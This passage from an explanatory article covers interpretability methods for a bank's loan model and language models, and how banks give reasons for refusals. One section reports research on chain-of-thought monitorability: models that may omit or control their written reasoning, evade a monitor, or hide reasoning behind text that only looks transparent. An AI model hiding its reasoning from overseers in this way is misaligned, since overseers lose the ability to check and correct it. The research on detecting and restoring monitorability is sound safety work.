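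On four financial datasets, removing the weakest features barely reduced predictive performance. Simpler rules could still predict well even when they no longer reproduced the original model. A bank that simplifies its model should therefore also use the simple version to make decisions. If it made decisions with the 42-feature formula but took the reasons in its letters from the seven-feature rule, some applicants would get reasons that didn't apply to them.

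The bank can decide late to simplify its formula, because this requires only the trained formula and some data for testing. Replacing a black box with an additive model takes more work. Training may take only minutes if the bank has kept its data, but the bank then has to test the new model, get it approved internally and explain to some customers why their estimates have changed.

### Concept bottlenecks

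Additive models need meaningful features, and an image or a year of bank transactions doesn't come with any. A concept bottleneck model creates them by predicting in two steps:

x → c → y

A network estimates a set of named concepts from the raw input. A second model, usually a simple one, then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. Koh and colleagues formalised this design in 2020, according to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models with built-in explanations.

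A bank that analyses transactions might choose the concepts "irregular income", "late rent", "growing card debt" and "gambling". If the second step, which computes the score from these concepts, is linear, each concept contributes an exact amount to the applicant's score, as in an additive model. A loan officer can also correct a concept. If the network rates an applicant's income as irregular because her employer switched payroll companies, the officer can set that concept to zero and have the system recalculate the risk.

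Labelling takes the most work, because someone has to mark which concepts apply to each past case. With 5,000 cases, four concepts and 20 seconds per judgement, labelling would take about 111 hours. If the team later thinks of a fifth concept, someone has to go through the cases again.

Even a labeled concept can encode more than its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. The model's explanation would correctly predict what happens when someone changes the concept's value, but the name would describe only part of what the value encodes. In lending, this could be worse than having no explanation, because if "irregular income" also encoded nationality, discrimination would look like a sound business reason.

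A strict concept bottleneck loses any useful information that the chosen concepts don't cover, which often lowers its accuracy. Hybrid models let some information bypass the concepts, which helps accuracy but leaves part of each prediction that the concepts don't explain. Other models learn their concepts without labels, which saves work before training but means someone has to figure out afterwards what the concepts mean.

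Researchers have also tried adding concepts after training. One method leaves the original network unchanged, looks for a direction in its internal numbers that matches each concept, and trains a new final step on those directions alone. It can work with a modest set of examples per concept instead of labels for every past case. But the resulting model may decide some applications differently from the original, so the bank has to repeat its tests.

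If developers keep the old final step and just read off the concepts, those concepts may not explain the estimate. As Madsen and colleagues point out, a network can contain information without using it. For example, developers might find "late rent" in the network's internal numbers even though it has no effect on the estimate.

Gao and colleagues describe another kind of conversion, which produces B-cos language models. Developers take a pretrained model, replace its standard calculations with ones that tie its output more closely to the relevant parts of the input, and train it further. This avoids training a model from scratch, but it requires full access to the pretrained model.

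### Language models with explanations built in

A bank might use a language model to read employers' letters or answer applicants' questions. Late changes are much more expensive here, since training such a model takes weeks on hundreds of processors. Gao and colleagues call a model's explanation intrinsic only if the parts that people can read are on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. They sort the designs by five principles:

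- **Functional transparency:** each step has a clear mathematical meaning, as in additive models. Such models may express less and train less efficiently.
- **Concept alignment:** internal variables correspond to named concepts. This may require labels or limit what the model can express.
- **Representational decomposability:** different factors stay in separate parts of the model's internal numbers. The Backpack model, for example, gives each word several fixed vectors for its different senses and adds them up in proportions that depend on the context.
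- **Explicit modularisation:** a router sends each input to a few specialised modules, so people can see which ones took part. They may still not know what a module did.
- **Latent sparsity:** training encourages the model to leave most of its pathways inactive for any given input, so there is less to inspect. Strong constraints of this kind can make training harder.

Steerling-8B is the largest test so far of the idea that developers can plan a language model's explanations from the start. Madsen and colleagues require three kinds of explanation for any output. Input attribution identifies the words in the prompt that mattered. Concept attribution breaks the output down into contributions from topics and ideas. Training-data attribution uses the index described above to find similar passages in the training data.

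To make this possible, they changed five parts of the usual training process:

1. **Data:** they labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts. A language model first tagged a sample of 44 million passages, software grouped the tags into concepts, and a smaller model applied these to the whole corpus.
2. **Architecture:** they inserted a concept module just before the step that chooses the next words. It divides the model's internal state into named concepts (k), unnamed concepts (u) and a remainder (ε). The score of any word y is then an exact sum, k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y, where W_y holds the model's weights for that word.
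3. **Training task:** the model learns by filling in words that the developers have masked. Input attribution compares a word with a mask, which works because the model has often had to deal with missing words.
4. **Penalties:** extra terms in the training objective penalise wrong concepts, overlap between named and unnamed concepts, and a large remainder.
5. **Evaluation:** the developers tracked how interpretable the model was as well as how well it performed.

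The concepts are of mixed quality. Nine people rated the words most typical of 100 sampled concepts. They recognised a concept in 55 per cent of the ratings and judged the words incoherent or noisy in 17 per cent.

The model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (pieces of words). It averages 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size average between 48.2 and 67.3 per cent. Four of the six score more than 8 points higher. But all six used between 2 and 16 times as much computing power, and their training data differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance.

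The developers also trained pairs of smaller models with and without the concept module. They conclude that the module has a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with computing power, and that the loss in performance doesn't grow with scale. This is better evidence, though the models had well below 8 billion parameters. Their decision to keep the remainder suggests that there is some loss. Removing it would have made every prediction go through the concepts, but performance dropped too much without it.

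They report that the concept module accounts for 87.6 per cent of the model's predictions on average. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one, so the share that a reader could understand from the concepts' names is smaller.

The project also provides some evidence that steering can be improved after the main training run. The developers wanted people to be able to steer the model by strengthening a concept, but after the main run this lowered the quality of its text, and strengthening some of the rarer concepts had no effect. Training had never included such interventions. In a test, the developers added four short training phases of about 400 million tokens each. On a scale from 0 to 2, text quality under steering rose from 0.99 to 1.14, and the model's other abilities barely changed.

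Those phases used roughly 0.1 per cent of all the training data. A late addition can evidently require little data if the structure it depends on, here the concept module, is already in place. Madsen and colleagues expect weaker guarantees when such constraints are added only in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

### Training and written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering. This text, called the chain of thought, is easy to read and requires no special architecture, but whether it is informative depends partly on training. Saxe, Shlegeris and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this way of monitoring models may be fragile, and they recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

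In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied two warning signs. The first is how well a model can solve problems without writing anything down, because a model that does this well could leave important steps out of its written reasoning. The second is how well it can control what it writes there. The researchers found that pretraining a model to predict text better improved its unwritten reasoning, as did some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards, and training on model-generated data could increase its control over the written text.

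They call these measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence on pretraining and calls on the leading developers to publish the same comparison for their models. If the pattern holds, developers can't easily avoid the problem, because the aim of pretraining is better prediction.

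It is less clear how post-training, the stage that follows pretraining, affects models' control over their reasoning. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that this control fell quickly with more post-training, but Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training, can increase it. Different training methods may well have different effects, so a developer would have to measure this control in each new model.

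Further training may restore reasoning that has become uninformative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that carries information about its output. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for instance because earlier training had compressed it or taught the model to evade a monitor. All three improved. According to the full paper of the same title, a training objective can't guarantee that a model won't learn to conceal its reasoning behind text that only looks transparent. A text can also predict an answer well without describing how the model arrived at it.

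A bank that rents a language model makes none of these choices. Before signing a contract, it can compare models and ask developers for their measurements. It shouldn't rely on the model's written reasoning for the reasons the law requires in a refusal letter.

### From several outputs to one decision

The last choice concerns the data pipes, and how they combine the outputs of different models. Suppose the bank also has a fraud model, and refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default exceeds 10 per cent or whose estimated risk of fraud exceeds 20 per cent. If an applicant's estimates are 14 and 3 per cent, the refusal is clearly due to the risk of default. The bank could instead use a weighted average, such as 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 3 = 11.8, to which default contributes exactly 11.2 and fraud 0.6. If it fed both estimates into another neural network, there would be no such simple division.

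The bank can change this step late, often without retraining either model, but the change helps explain only future decisions. To explain an old refusal, the bank must have logged either the original estimates or the inputs and software versions needed to recalculate them.

The table lists the main choices for a bank and, where relevant, for the developer of a language model. The costs are rough judgements.

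| Choice | What it enables | Last moment to make it | Cost of retrofitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down data sources and the reasons for exclusions | Explaining why the training data look as they do | While the people who know can still be asked | Some research if they are still around; otherwise often impossible |
| Keep the training data, code and random seed | Tracing predictions to past cases; retraining | Before anyone deletes or overwrites them | Impossible for deleted data without another copy |
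| Save checkpoints | Estimating a past case's influence over the course of training | During training | Another training run: minutes for a small loan model, weeks for a language model |
| Use readable features and store how they were made | Reasons in terms that applicants know | Before training | Low if the original inputs and recipes exist; otherwise new features and retraining |
| Choose an additive model | Exact contributions to each score | Before training | Retraining, testing and approval |
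| Label concepts and train a bottleneck | Named reasons from transactions, text or images; corrections by staff | Before training | Labelling, plus at least a new final step and new tests |
| Build a concept module into a language model | Exact contributions from named and unnamed concepts | Before pretraining | A new pretraining run, or fine-tuning with weaker guarantees |
| Protect the informativeness of written reasoning | Reading and monitoring a model's reasoning | Throughout training | An extra training stage, without a guarantee; not available to most customers |
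| Keep the outputs of separate models apart | Showing which model led to a refusal | Before the first decision | A software change for future cases; old cases need stored outputs, or inputs and versions |

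## What can still be explained after training

Suppose the bank already has a boosted-tree model that predicts defaults well, and nobody thought about explanations while building it. The model has no short list of contributions to look up. But the developers can still change an application, run it again and see what happens to the estimate. Many post-model techniques are systematic versions of this experiment, and they differ in what they need:

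| Technique | Access to the model | What else it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Queries | A way to vary the input and a measure of closeness | A small linear model that holds near one case |
| Shapley values | Queries | Background data or a reference case | Each feature's share of a prediction |
| Counterfactual explanation | Queries | A measure of distance and a list of features that may change | A changed input that gets a different decision |
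| Saliency map, Integrated Gradients | Weights | For Integrated Gradients, a baseline input | Each input's influence on a prediction |

Query access means being able to submit inputs and read the predictions. A bank may have query access even to a supplier's model it can't inspect. Gradient methods, in the last row, also need the weights, because they calculate how fast the prediction changes as each input changes slightly. They don't work on decision trees, whose predictions stay constant over a range of inputs and then jump, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. That leaves the bank with the three techniques that use queries.

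### LIME

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the idea that a model may be very complicated overall but simple in the neighbourhood of one case. The method has four steps:

1. Create many variations of the case.
2. Get the model's prediction for each variation.
3. Give more weight to variations that are closer to the original.
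4. Fit a linear model with only a few terms to these predictions.

The last step looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the complex model's prediction for variation z and π(z) is the weight for closeness. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

Gomes and colleagues illustrate this with a spam filter and the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)". LIME creates versions of the comment by deleting some of its seven parts at random. It weights each version by the share of parts that remain, so a version that lacks one part gets 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 and one that lacks three gets 0.57. The filter gives every version shown that contains "channel!" a 99 per cent probability of being spam, and every version without it 17 per cent. The linear model therefore gives "channel!" a large coefficient (6.18) and the other words they list a coefficient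 of zero.

LIME's explanation depends on how far the variations may differ from the original case. Suppose the loan model's estimate jumps when the debt-to-income ratio passes 40 per cent, and the applicant's ratio is 41. If all the variations lie between 40.5 and 41.5 per cent, LIME will show no effect from debt. If they range from 30 to 50 per cent, it will show a strong effect. Both linear models fit the variations they were built from, but only the second would show the applicant that debt mattered.

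### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. For a prediction, the features are the players, and the payout is the difference between this prediction and the average one. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S, or "coalition", of the other features, and n is the total number of features. The value v(S) is the average prediction when the features in S keep their actual values and all the others take values from the background data. The difference in the second bracket is what feature i adds to that coalition, and the first bracket weights the coalitions so that every order of adding the features counts equally.

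In Gomes and colleagues' example, a model predicts a price of €300,000 for an apartment, compared with an average of €310,000. The apartment measures 50 square metres, is on the second floor, has a park nearby and doesn't allow cats. To find the effect of the cat ban, one comparison keeps the apartment's park and area (the coalition) and takes the floor, in this case the first, from another apartment drawn at random. The model predicts €310,000 with the cat ban and €320,000 with the other apartment's rule, which allows cats. The ban therefore contributes −€10,000 in this comparison.

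The calculation repeats this with other borrowed apartments and for all eight coalitions of the other three features. The empty coalition and the full one each have a weight of 1/4, and the six in between have 1/12 each. The final shares are:

| Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Park nearby | +€30,000 |
| Area of 50 square metres | +€10,000 |
| Second floor | €0 |
| Cats banned | −€50,000 |
| **Total** | **−€10,000** |

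The shares always add up to the difference being explained, which LIME's coefficients generally don't.

The drawback is the amount of computation. With n features, each feature can join 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions of the others, which is 8 coalitions for 4 features and 524,288 for 20. Software usually samples the coalitions instead of evaluating them all, so the shares can vary slightly from run to run unless the developers fix the random seed. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is the best-known family of such methods.

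Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that in an additive model, a feature's Shapley value is its contribution minus that contribution's average. A bank with an additive model can therefore read the contributions directly from the model instead of estimating Shapley values by sampling.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. It is usually defined as the smallest change v to the input x for which the decision on x + v differs from the decision on x. For the refused applicant, it might be "The bank would have approved the loan if your debt-to-income ratio had been 36 per cent instead of 41."

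Finding the "smallest" change requires a measure of distance, which the bank has to choose because the data don't determine it. For example, the bank must decide whether reducing the debt ratio by five percentage points is a smaller change than staying in a job for another two years. It also has to exclude changes that nobody can make.

Gomes and colleagues define counterfactuals more loosely, as training examples from another class. For a cancer detection model, the counterfactual might be a scan of healthy tissue, shown next to the patient's own. The two scans may differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference would have changed the result. This method also requires access to the training data.

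Günther and colleagues call any case with a different decision a "weak" counterfactual and the nearest such case a "strong" one. They point out that practical software searches by rules of thumb and can't guarantee that it has found the nearest case. The individual statement given to an applicant can still be correct, because the bank can run the changed application through the model first.

### Failures found between 2018 and 2022

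Researchers had documented serious problems with these techniques before Gomes and colleagues published their process. One concerned saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes a test in which researchers replace a trained network's weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and compare the maps before and after. The random network has lost what it learned, so a map that explains the trained network should change.

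The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as methods whose attribution maps don't depend on the network's weights. Such a map can look convincing because it traces the outlines of objects, which are in the picture whatever the network has learned.

Gradient methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to random weights, according to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result also depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed when each picture contained two objects and only one of them determined the label. *Disentangling Visual Transformers*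 (2025) applied the original test to a newer type of vision model, and the model's maps changed as they should. The test is good at exposing useless maps, but a map that passes may still be wrong.

The methods also often contradict each other. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

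The researchers then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which have seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features, possibly because more features leave more room to differ. But LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on images divided into large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so disagreement varies a good deal with the data.

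In a second study, about 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. They also described how they resolve such conflicts in their own work. In 86 per cent of the answers, they gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no rule.

Both problems can arise when everyone is honest. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) addressed models built to mislead these two methods. The methods are vulnerable because the artificial applications they generate often describe people who couldn't exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of repayment history. A dishonest lender could train a filter to recognise such cases, apply a harmless rule to them, and discriminate against real applicants. An auditor who relied on the explanations would see mostly the harmless rule.

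### What a disagreement means

Two explanation methods may disagree because they measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods share their settings, including the baseline and the way they vary the input. A basic saliency map measures sensitivity to tiny changes, while SHAP measures the effect of replacing whole values, so their feature rankings need not match. The paper recommends checking first that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, and then comparing how they treat absent features.

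*GRANITE* (2026) argues that explanation methods disagree mainly because they differ in how they divide the joint effects of features and how they treat correlated features. It proposes splitting the data into regions where these effects are small, so that the methods agree within each region. For the loan model, that might mean separately explaining predictions for applicants with short and long employment.

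It can be hard to tell which explanation method is better, as an industrial example shows. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) applied SHAP and Integrated Gradients to a neural network that detects faults in a simulated chemical plant. The methods mostly agreed but differed on four faults. For a fault in the reactor's cooling water, both picked the reactor temperature, the cooling water temperature and the cooling water valve. When the mix of incoming chemicals varied, however, SHAP picked the compressor's work and the temperature of the separator's cooling water, while Integrated Gradients again picked the reactor's cooling system.

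The researchers thought SHAP might be more informative here because the variables it identified had departed further from normal. However, the size of that departure describes the plant and doesn't show which variables the network used. All four variables had changed considerably, and the network could have detected the fault from any of them. An engineer looking for the fault may well prefer SHAP's answer, but a developer who wants to know what the network used has no reason to prefer it.

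Developers can also train the model so that the explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) shows how developers can control the amount of disagreement during training. People then don't have to choose between explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. This approach also requires developers to plan for a post-model technique before training.

Changing the model can change the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that models of different types can receive different attributions even when their predictions match. Attributions can also differ within a Rashomon set, a group of models that perform about equally well. A bank that replaces its model should therefore expect the reasons it gives for its decisions to change, even if hardly any of the decisions do.

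### The same refusal, different reasons

The most important setting for a lender is the baseline against which an applicant is compared. A Shapley value always explains a difference from that baseline, and the lender has to choose it. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of a simulated applicant who has recently fallen badly behind on payments and uses 53 per cent of her available credit. When she is compared with a broad sample of people who narrowly passed, her missed payments contribute most to the gap. With the same model and the same file, her credit use contributes most when she is compared with people who passed despite similar payment problems and who use 27 per cent of their credit on average.

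Both answers are valid. The first explains why she did worse than approved applicants in general, and the second why she did worse than approved applicants like her. In the United States, the official commentary on Regulation B gives two acceptable comparisons, with the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score or with the average among all applicants, but doesn't require a particular method. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a reference close to the line between approval and refusal. An applicant wants to know how she fell short of approval, and a comparison with an outstanding borrower wouldn't show her that.

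Shanklin and colleagues also examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal notices. It groups related features into factors, calculates each factor's Shapley value relative to an approved profile, and reports the factors with the largest values. In one case they describe, the procedure leaves out the most useful reasons. A short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

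| Factor | Shapley value | Reduction if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But improving either of the other two factors would help her more, because it would remove their whole joint effect. If the figure for her credit use were wrong, she would have no reason to check it.

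Ranking factors instead by how much each would help on its own fails in the opposite case. If the model adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing one changes nothing, so neither would appear as a reason. The bank can at least calculate both columns and look more closely at refusals where they disagree. It could also list up to four reasons, which would cover everything in this example.

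### How much one explanation can reveal

Günther and colleagues asked what someone can safely conclude from an explanation, assuming the software calculates it perfectly. Suppose an auditor knows what type of model the bank uses and what that model predicted for one applicant. Many models fit this knowledge, but an explanation may rule some of them out. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could predict for other people.

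Common explanations are provably uninformative when the model can be arbitrarily complex. For decision trees of unlimited depth, one applicant's SHAP values are compatible with any pattern of predictions on any finite sample of other applicants. These values depend only on the average prediction and on the predictions for cases that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can give those cases the predictions needed to produce the explanation and still predict anything for everyone else. Collecting explanations for any finite number of applicants doesn't solve this.

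The result holds even for additive models if the curves can jump arbitrarily. An explanation might show that five months in a job added 0.41 to the applicant's score, but with such a curve, the applicant can infer nothing from this about the effect of six months. The bank can solve this problem by showing the whole curve, which a black box doesn't have.

Explanations become informative when the auditor also knows that the model is simple in some way, such as having trees of limited depth. Weak counterfactuals also require this knowledge to be informative. A strong counterfactual is informative without it, because it guarantees that every case closer to the applicant than the counterfactual gets the same decision she did.

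These are worst-case results, and the definition doesn't measure how much an explanation reveals. The bank's model might consist of 500 trees, each six levels deep, equivalent to one tree of at most 3,000 levels. Because its depth is limited, SHAP values count as informative, though they may rule out very little. The researchers also leave open what an auditor could conclude with high probability instead of certainty. The bank should tell an auditor how complex its model is, and nobody should treat a list of SHAP values as a description of how the model behaves in general.

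### The case against ordinary training, and the defence

In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues traced the failures to ordinary training, which rewards a model only for predicting well. It does not encourage the model to respond sensibly when an input is missing, or to organise its calculations into parts that people can interpret. Post-model techniques assume that the model has some of these properties and then look for them.

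"Explanation Engineering" defines a faithful explanation by two conditions. It must correctly predict what happens when someone changes the model or its input, and training must have prepared the model for such changes. Gradients can fail the first condition, because they describe the effect of tiny changes while people usually want to know about large ones. LIME and SHAP can fail the second if they feed the model inputs unlike any it has seen. Another problem is that sparse autoencoders, which look for meaningful features inside a language model, produce different features when they are retrained from a different random start.

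The argument shows that ordinary training doesn't guarantee faithful explanations, but not that they are usually unfaithful. The paper accepts that each kind of method can succeed in principle. It is mainly about language models and comes from researchers who are developing an alternative. A loan model with 20 features is easier to explain. Developers can take replacement values from real applicants with similar files, which avoids most impossible combinations, and they can check a predicted effect by running the changed application through the model.

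Rudin makes a broader objection, which *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reviews before answering the critics. She argues that an explanation completely faithful to the model would be the same as the model, so nobody would need the original. This is convincing for an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model, but less so for one that answers a narrow question. For example, the bank can answer "What would the estimate be if I paid off my credit card?" exactly by running the model once.

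Many defenders of post-model techniques make only modest claims for them. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that imperfect approximations of a model can still give scientists justified understanding. Despite their proofs, Günther and colleagues consider the techniques useful for exploring data and debugging code.

The defence is strongest for debugging, because developers can test what an explanation suggests. Gomes and colleagues describe a model that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 92.4 per cent accuracy. For one message, LIME indicated that deleting the word "Posting" would lower the probability of atheism from 58 to 43 per cent. The word comes from the email header and has nothing to do with religion. A count showed that it appeared in 21.6 per cent of the training messages but in only two from the Christian group, so the model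 had learned a quirk of the dataset that wouldn't help it elsewhere.

LIME didn't have to be reliable for this to work, because the developers could check its output. If it had highlighted a harmless word, they would have lost a few minutes. A refused applicant can't check the reason she is given, so a wrong one may lead her to spend a year fixing something that didn't affect the decision.

### Choosing between pre-model and post-model techniques

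Gomes and colleagues suggest using post-model techniques when the system already exists or the model can't be explained by its own structure. Their example is a bank that has an excellent fraud detector but may no longer have the training data. They suggest building explanations in when the data or weights may not be available later, or when people need explanations in real time. Their example of this approach is a self-driving car.

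Already having a trained model is a good reason to explain it after training rather than replace it, but the reason is weaker when retraining is easy. It makes sense to keep a fraud detector that took years to tune, while a loan model that trains in minutes may not be worth keeping.

Not having the training data matters less than the preprint suggests. Without it, a bank can't retrain the model, but it can still calculate Shapley values using recent applications as background data. Recent applications may even be more suitable, since they describe the people the model is now used to assess.

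Planning an explanation early doesn't necessarily make it faster to produce, so the argument from speed is flawed. Computing a gradient takes about as long as making one or two predictions, so a post-model technique can be fast enough to use in a car. A separate component could still be slow even if developers planned it from the start.

For models that are already easy to explain, the preprint recommends model-specific techniques. For the rest, it suggests starting with LIME because it is general and easy to apply, then trying as many other methods as possible to get a better result, with LIME as the reference.

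Krishna and colleagues found that LIME's explanations agreed most with those of other methods on tabular data and text, which gives some support for using it as a reference. But agreement doesn't show that LIME is right. Lending poses a particular difficulty because most borrowers repay, so a bank will usually have far fewer defaults than repayments to learn from. Lumadjeng and colleagues cite research on credit scoring in which LIME and SHAP explanations became less stable as the classes became more unequal in size.

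The advice to compare many methods has held up less well. Nearly all the data scientists in the 2022 interviews already did this, and it left them with conflicts they had no principled way to settle. Comparing methods can help a developer look for problems, since a disagreement may point to features that act together. But it is risky when the bank is choosing what to tell applicants, because the bank could pick whichever of six methods gives the least embarrassing reasons without applicants knowing.

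If the bank is building a new loan model, it should normally use an additive one for the decisions, since additive models are often nearly as accurate as black-box ones. Post-model techniques are still useful during development, for instance to find out why a black-box version does better on some applicants. If they reveal a joint effect that the additive model lacks, the developers can add a term for it.

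If the bank has to keep its boosted trees, perhaps because they prevent enough defaults to pass the limit it set in advance, it can still give reasons for its decisions. It should choose one method and one reference group before looking at any results, and write down why. For Shapley values, it has to keep the background data and the random seed with the model version, or it can't reproduce an applicant's reasons a year later. It should also run every change it suggests to an applicant through the model. American lenders must give accurate reasons however complex the model is, even though the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on complex models in 2025.

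Even this may be impractical with a bought-in model. If the bank samples 1,000 coalitions and averages each over 100 background applicants, explaining one refusal takes 100,000 queries. That may take seconds on the bank's own server, but at one cent per query it would cost 1,000 euros.

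## Turning extracted information into explanations people receive

By the end of the third stage, the bank can list what each input contributed to the applicant's score, such as +0.72 for her debt-to-income ratio. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) observes that neither a loan officer nor an applicant reads such a list. It leaves out what the applicant would have to know: what the ratio means, where the bank got the figures for it, what counts as high and what she can do about it.

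Gomes and colleagues think that machine-learning engineers often stop after extracting the information. Their fourth and fifth stages, explanation formulation and interface design, cover turning that information into an explanation and presenting it to people.

### Connecting the facts and adding what the model lacks

Formulation starts by linking what the team knows about the data, features, model and data pipes, ideally in a chain from the original data to the decision. For the applicant's debts, the chain might start with a credit agency reporting payments of 1,066 euros a month. The bank divides this by her income of 2,600 euros and gets 41 per cent. The model then adds 0.72 to her score. Her total score corresponds to an estimated risk of 14 per cent, and the bank refuses anyone above 10. If the agency has confused her with someone else, she needs to see the first link.

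An accurate attribution can mislead if it leaves out how features depend on each other. Pratama and Tseng trained a model on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. One of its most influential features was the lender's grade for the loan, from A to G, while a previous default on the applicant's file ranked sixteenth out of 17. But the grade depends partly on credit history, so a previous default can count heavily through the grade. A letter based only on the attributions would not mention the default. A team can avoid this by tracing every composite feature back to its inputs before writing the explanation.

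Sometimes an explanation needs knowledge that the system doesn't contain. Gomes and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses an illness mainly from temperature and heart rate. To explain why those symptoms suggest that illness, the developers would need a source of medical knowledge and a way to connect it to the model's inputs. The bank mostly needs simpler additions, such as plain definitions and instructions for correcting an agency's file. It should be careful with wording that suggests a cause, since the model has learned only correlations.

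The team then chooses a form and content for each audience. The form could be text, a picture or a conversation, and the preprint mentions a voice-operated system that people can question about its decisions. When the bank refuses an application, it needs to give the applicant text that they can keep and show to an adviser.

### On request, as a prompt or always visible

Gomes and colleagues describe three ways to deliver an explanation. The examples from the bank are illustrative.

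| Mode | Example at the bank | Advantages | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request | A "Why?" button in the applicant's online account | People stay in control | Harder to collect data on use |
| Prompt | A pop-up that asks the loan officer to check the reasons when an estimate is close to the limit | Easy to collect data on use; may prevent mistakes | Tires people if it appears often |
| Always visible | Reasons beside every estimate on the developer's screen | Steady supply for people who monitor the system | Takes up space; people may not notice it |

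The bank can easily count clicks on a button, but it can't tell whether people who didn't click were satisfied or never saw the button. Explanations on request also favour people who know they can ask. The main reasons for a refusal therefore belong in the letter, while details such as how the bank trained the model are well suited to explanation on request.

The timing of an explanation matters most when someone can still intervene. A self-driving car has to explain a turn before making it, but explaining every turn would become tiresome, so the designers have to decide which ones to explain. A loan officer should likewise see the reasons before confirming a refusal, because afterwards the officer is more likely to defend it than to question it. Other explanations are needed only much later, for instance by investigators after a car accident, so the system has to keep a log.

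The preprint also recommends letting people choose the level of detail and ask follow-up questions. Lastly, it suggests that the system could collect feedback on its explanations and adapt them to users' preferences. This is riskier because explanations could become pleasing instead of true, as in the preprint's example of the car that stops in the rain. The bank could safely let feedback change the wording and length of its letters, but not the choice of reasons.

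### How Explainability-by-Design produces a sentence

Gomes and colleagues offer questions and advice for these stages, but no software. Huynh and colleagues built a working system for much the same purpose. In their Explainability-by-Design approach, a domain expert such as a lawyer first writes the explanation requirements. Each requirement must list the minimum content and give an example of the finished text. In the credit card scenario, one requirement comes from data protection law and calls for an explanation addressed to the applicant. The explanation must state that the decision was automated and identify the main data the system used. The example text mentions her application and a credit score from an agency.

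A data engineer then carries out four tasks:

| Task | What the engineer does | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model the provenance | Finds the data, activities and people behind a decision and designs patterns for recording them | Explanation requirements; descriptions of the application's data flows, with sample data | Provenance patterns; sample provenance records |
| 2. Build queries | Writes searches that find the facts each explanation needs | Explanation requirements; sample records | Provenance queries |
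| 3. Build explanation plans | Turns each example text into sentence structures with gaps for those facts | Explanation requirements; queries | Explanation plans; a dictionary of terms and audiences |
| 4. Deploy the service | Configures the explanation software and tries it on sample data | All the patterns, queries, plans and the dictionary; data flows | A working "Explanation Assistant"; test explanations |

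The patterns use PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard that describes history in terms of entities (such as a credit report), activities (such as scoring) and agents (such as the credit agency). A simple pattern might be "record R came from provider P." When the bank makes a decision, its lending software sends the values of R and P to the Explanation Assistant, which stores them and assembles the full provenance record only when someone requests an explanation.

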